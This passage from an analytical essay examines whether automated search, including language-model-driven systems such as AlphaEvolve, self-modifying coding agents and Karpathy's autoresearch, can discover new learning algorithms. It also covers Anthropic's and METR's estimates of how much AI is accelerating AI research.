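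The compute needed to find a good optimiser is no longer the obstacle. The best results are about level with the best hand-made optimisers, but they include parts copied from those optimisers, and none of these studies tested a model anywhere near the size of current leading ones. Optimisers are also unusually well suited to automated search because they affect the loss from the first training step.

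### What engineers can leave out of evolution

Under natural selection, an animal's genes could spread only after it had lived long enough to breed. An engineer can stop a poor learner after a minute, copy a good one, or restart it from the middle of a run, as ELO does. An engineered search can also select only for the ability to learn, which avoids much of the waste that Shulman and Bostrom described, and it can start with gradient descent, which AutoML-Zero had to rediscover.

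Suitable tasks are still hard to obtain. Metz and colleagues point out that researchers can gather text and images from the internet, but have no comparable way to collect the thousands of varied tasks that a search for learners needs. Trials may also still need to be long if the aim is a learner that keeps building on its own ideas for months. Byrnes doubted that a search could be practical for this reason.

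In Cotra's genome anchor, each trial takes about 1.7×10^24 FLOP, so the compute used to train Grok 4 would cover roughly 300 trials. With pass-or-fail scores, those trials would supply at most 300 bits. That could be enough to find a formula like the 104-bit loss function of Co-Reyes and colleagues, if the search space were well chosen, but it is far too few to set DiscoRL's 754,000 parameters. Meta-gradients would supply much more information, but computing them would mean backpropagating through years of simulated experience or ignoring most of it.

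Restarting from a saved learner would avoid repeating those early years. But the saved learner would have done all its learning under an older version of the rule, so the search might find a rule that improves an already capable learner but fails on one that starts from nothing. Such a rule could be good enough for a developer who already has a capable language model.

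## Language models that propose the next learning algorithm

A capable language model can also write the candidates for a search. Evolution and most evolutionary searches make changes at random, then test which ones help. A model trained on the machine learning literature can instead propose changes that there is already some reason to expect will work. The outer loop still tests every candidate and builds on the best.

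This matters most when each trial takes so much compute that only a few can be run. Under Cotra's genome anchor, Grok 4's training compute would be enough for about 300 trials. If one random change in 10,000 is an improvement, 300 trials will probably find none, but they will find about 30 if a language model proposes the changes and one proposal in ten helps. Byrnes's estimate that a slow search could gather only dozens of bits counts just what the search learns from its own trials, and a language model also contributes what it learned in training.

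The drawback is that a language model may keep proposing ideas people have already had. For example, Goldie and colleagues got a near-copy of the Adam optimizer from one.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the best-known system of this kind, in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its loop:

1. A person writes instructions, a program to start from, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate.
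2. AlphaEvolve samples programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve compiles and runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database holds more than the top-scoring program. It can keep several separate populations, or the best program of each kind, so the search can return to a design that looked unpromising at first.

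*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data centre scheduling, circuit design and code for matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made the code for them 23% faster and cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Code that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, so this code must have accounted for only about 5% of training time. For a run the size of Grok 4's, 1% is 5×10^24 FLOP, more than the entire search for VeLO used. The speedup did not change how Gemini learns.

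People still do a lot of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores would guide the search to valid solutions. The language model matters less than one might expect. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

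### Evolving a complete learning rule

The same kind of loop can search for a learning rule if the evaluator trains agents with each candidate. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) did this for reinforcement learning in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. Each candidate was a program that computed a loss from an agent's experience. It could include extra parts, such as a network that predicts what will happen next. The researchers used the same policy network design and the Adam optimiser throughout, so that differences in performance would come from the rule.

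They also banned the mechanisms that most standard methods rely on. A candidate algorithm could not learn from the kind of prediction errors that dopamine is thought to signal, use its own estimates of future reward as targets, or pair a network that acts with one that judges the actions. They wanted to see whether a language model would find an unfamiliar method when it couldn't use the standard ones.

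The language model usually rewrote one component of an existing rule, and otherwise combined two rules. Each candidate trained five agents in each of five simple environments, and its score was the average of their best results on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten generations took about 300 hours on four graphics processors. In each population, the model proposed only 240 candidates, compared with 30,000 in the search for Lion. Searches with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached scores of 0.65 to 0.69, while searches with Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 0.37 to 0.47.

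The best rules from the two GPT-5.2 searches both rely on planning. The first, CG-FPD, learns a model of the environment, plans a few steps ahead with it, and trains the agent to imitate the plans. The second, DF-CWP-CP, works backwards through short imagined futures to find changes in behaviour that would improve them. Sygkounas and colleagues compared them with four hand-made methods, PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC, in ten environments. These are seven of the results, where higher is better:

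| Environment | Used in the search? | Best hand-made method | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | −106 | −109 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 250 | 241 | 261 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −62 | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 248 | 220 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Reacher | No | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |

CG-FPD beat every hand-made method in two of the ten environments, tied for the best score in two and scored below the best hand-made method in the other six. The Swimmer result is impressive because the search never used that environment. However, the scores come from the best point in each training run, and agents often got worse afterwards. The researchers also tuned the evolved rules' numerical settings before the comparison.

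Sygkounas and colleagues describe the rules as "novel recombinations" of existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally new ones. That seems right, since people had already trained agents to imitate planners and to learn from imagined futures. The ban ruled out one family of known methods, and the language model used another. But CG-FPD is more than a standard method with a part missing, because its best scores fell when the researchers gave its planner an estimate of future reward. This happened in all three environments for which they report figures.

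### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model together with a program that decides what the model sees, which tools it can use and how it checks its work. Such an agent can edit that program. Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical self-modifying program, the Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which Clune co-wrote, replaces the proof with tests on programming problems. The system picks an agent from an archive and has it modify its own code. It discards new versions that fail the tests and adds the others to the archive, so a later agent can branch off from any of them.

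In the original experiments, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model's weights stayed the same, so the gain came from better tools and working methods. People wrote the procedures for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents could not modify them.

Later systems relax some of these limits. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This helps because the best programmer in the archive may not produce the best successors. The same paper says that Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, another of these later systems, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. These systems improve how an agent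 uses a language model, but not how the model itself learns from data.

### Karpathy's automated experiments

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, which gives an agent a training script for a small language model and a measure of success. The agent changes the script, trains the model for up to five minutes, and uses the result to decide what to try next. At that rate it can run 288 experiments a day. According to Willison (2026), the agent worked on nanochat, the program on which coding models had given Karpathy so much trouble in 2025. Karpathy was surprised that the agent found improvements, because he thought he had already tuned the code well by hand.

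The blog Garry's List reports that the agent kept 29 changes from 276 experiments in a larger run. A success rate of about one in ten is very high for a search over programs, but it doesn't show how large the improvements were or how many would appear again in a second test. Five-minute trials may also favour changes that help only at the beginning of training, as Wu and colleagues found with learning rates.

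Autoresearch follows a single line of changes, so it can get stuck at a local optimum. Karpathy said the next step was to have many agents explore in parallel, like a research community, according to Fortune (2026). He also claimed that a swarm of agents could improve any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a variant of autoresearch to make the company's template software 53% faster. That supports Karpathy's claim, but also shows that the method is a general way of optimising code and needs no particular insight into learning.

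### Anthropic's measures of its own research

AI companies have much more compute for such experiments than Karpathy does. Anthropic has published several self-reported measures of how well Claude, its language model, can do AI research.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude has to make the training code for a small model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

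Claude's 52-fold speed-up is better read as evidence that it has improved at making training code faster. Anthropic warns against assuming that a leading training run could be sped up as much, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code was. A 52-fold speed-up of a leading run would be worth about two and a half years of growth in training compute at the recent rate. The test also can't show whether Claude would find a better learning rule, because it measures only how much faster the same training gets done.

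In a more open-ended project, closer to a search for new methods, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products.

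Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement about what to do next in a research session. On 129 occasions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, another copy of Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 occasions when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The second result suggests that good researchers still had an advantage in choosing which ideas to try, which is the main contribution a language model makes to a search.

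In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* notes that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that an agent based on Claude sorted the 15,000 tasks used for the measurement, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to rate AI's work. The 26% is also a share of tasks rather than a measure of speed. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

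### How much faster AI research has become

Anthropic has estimated a much smaller overall speed-up than 52-fold. In its August 2026 risk report, it described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

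METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that METR considers this share uncertain.

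METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's earlier ones partly because it includes models Anthropic had not released. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded the August report had understated the acceleration. The new estimate could still be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

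In informal polls, employees estimated a much larger gain, with the newest internal model making them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate were right, Anthropic's progress would not necessarily be 12 times as fast. If half of the work became 12 times as fast and the other half, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before, progress would be only about 1.85 times as fast.

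A rise in benchmark scores also doesn't show what caused it, since better data, fewer bugs, more experiments or a new learning rule could each raise scores. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes would help others go faster. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude has contributed any new principle of learning.

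### Research questions without a score

Finding a new principle may require research in which nobody knows beforehand how to measure success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

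The agents did all of the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas close to those of the original authors, then dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They also asked other AI systems for reviews, which identified many of the problems the authors later raised, but they mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

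Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software gave similar results, so the failures weren't peculiar to one model. Newer models may not fail in the same ways, and the researchers plan to test them. But one would expect such failures from systems that are good at improving a score. Autoresearch gets a number every five minutes showing whether a change helped, while these agents had to decide for themselves whether an idea had failed or they had tested it poorly.

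### Faster training and new principles of learning

Most of these results concern speed or engineering:

| Project | What the language model changed | What the tests rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini | How chips divide up multiplications | Speed |
| Anthropic's training-code test | The code that trains a small model | Speed |
| Autoresearch | The training script of a small model | Results after a short training run |
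| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's own tools and methods | Success at programming |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | The learning rule | Reward in simple environments |

The difference affects how far the gains can go, as the two imaginary learning rules from the discussion of search costs show. Doubling the speed of training under rule A lets a developer do twice as much of it, which lowers the avoidable loss by about 3%. Switching to rule B makes the avoidable loss fall by about 5% each time the computation doubles, so the advantage grows with scale. No project in the table has demonstrated an improvement like the switch from A to B in a large model.

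Speed can still help a search find new principles. If trials take half as much computation, a developer can test twice as many candidates or let each learner run for twice as long. Testing more candidates won't help if the language model keeps proposing variations on the same idea. Longer trials might help more, because short ones favour learners that improve quickly at first.

### Whether this counts as automated search

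Byrnes could reasonably call this programming. In his analogy the programmers take evolution's place, and a language model that writes readable code does a programmer's job. People can read CG-FPD and explain why it works, which they can't do for DiscoRL's 754,000 parameters. But Byrnes expected people to write the algorithm, partly because each trial in a search would be slow and provide so little information. That reason is much weaker if the search starts with the knowledge already in a language model.

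Clune would count it as automated search, since he now treats self-improving AI and AI-generating algorithms as the same thing. But it falls short of his 2019 proposal because people still choose the tasks and write the evaluators, which is much of what his third pillar was supposed to automate.

People who think pretraining already produces a learner see these projects as using that learner. Gradient descent gave the language model its knowledge of algorithms, and the model improves its next proposal by reading the results of earlier ones in its prompt. On this view, the most important outer loop was pretraining, which finished before the search began.

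People who use evolution to estimate how much compute this kind of search needs have reason to treat the language-model results separately. A language model can draw on research papers, and researchers had already done much of the work of finding the ideas in them. Evolution had no such source, so a language model finding an algorithm with little compute doesn't show that most of evolution's 10^41 FLOP was wasted.

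I think "automated search" accurately describes Sygkounas and colleagues' experiment, because no person told the language model to use planning. The term fits AlphaEvolve less well when experts spend months adjusting the evaluator, because they are then doing part of the search themselves.
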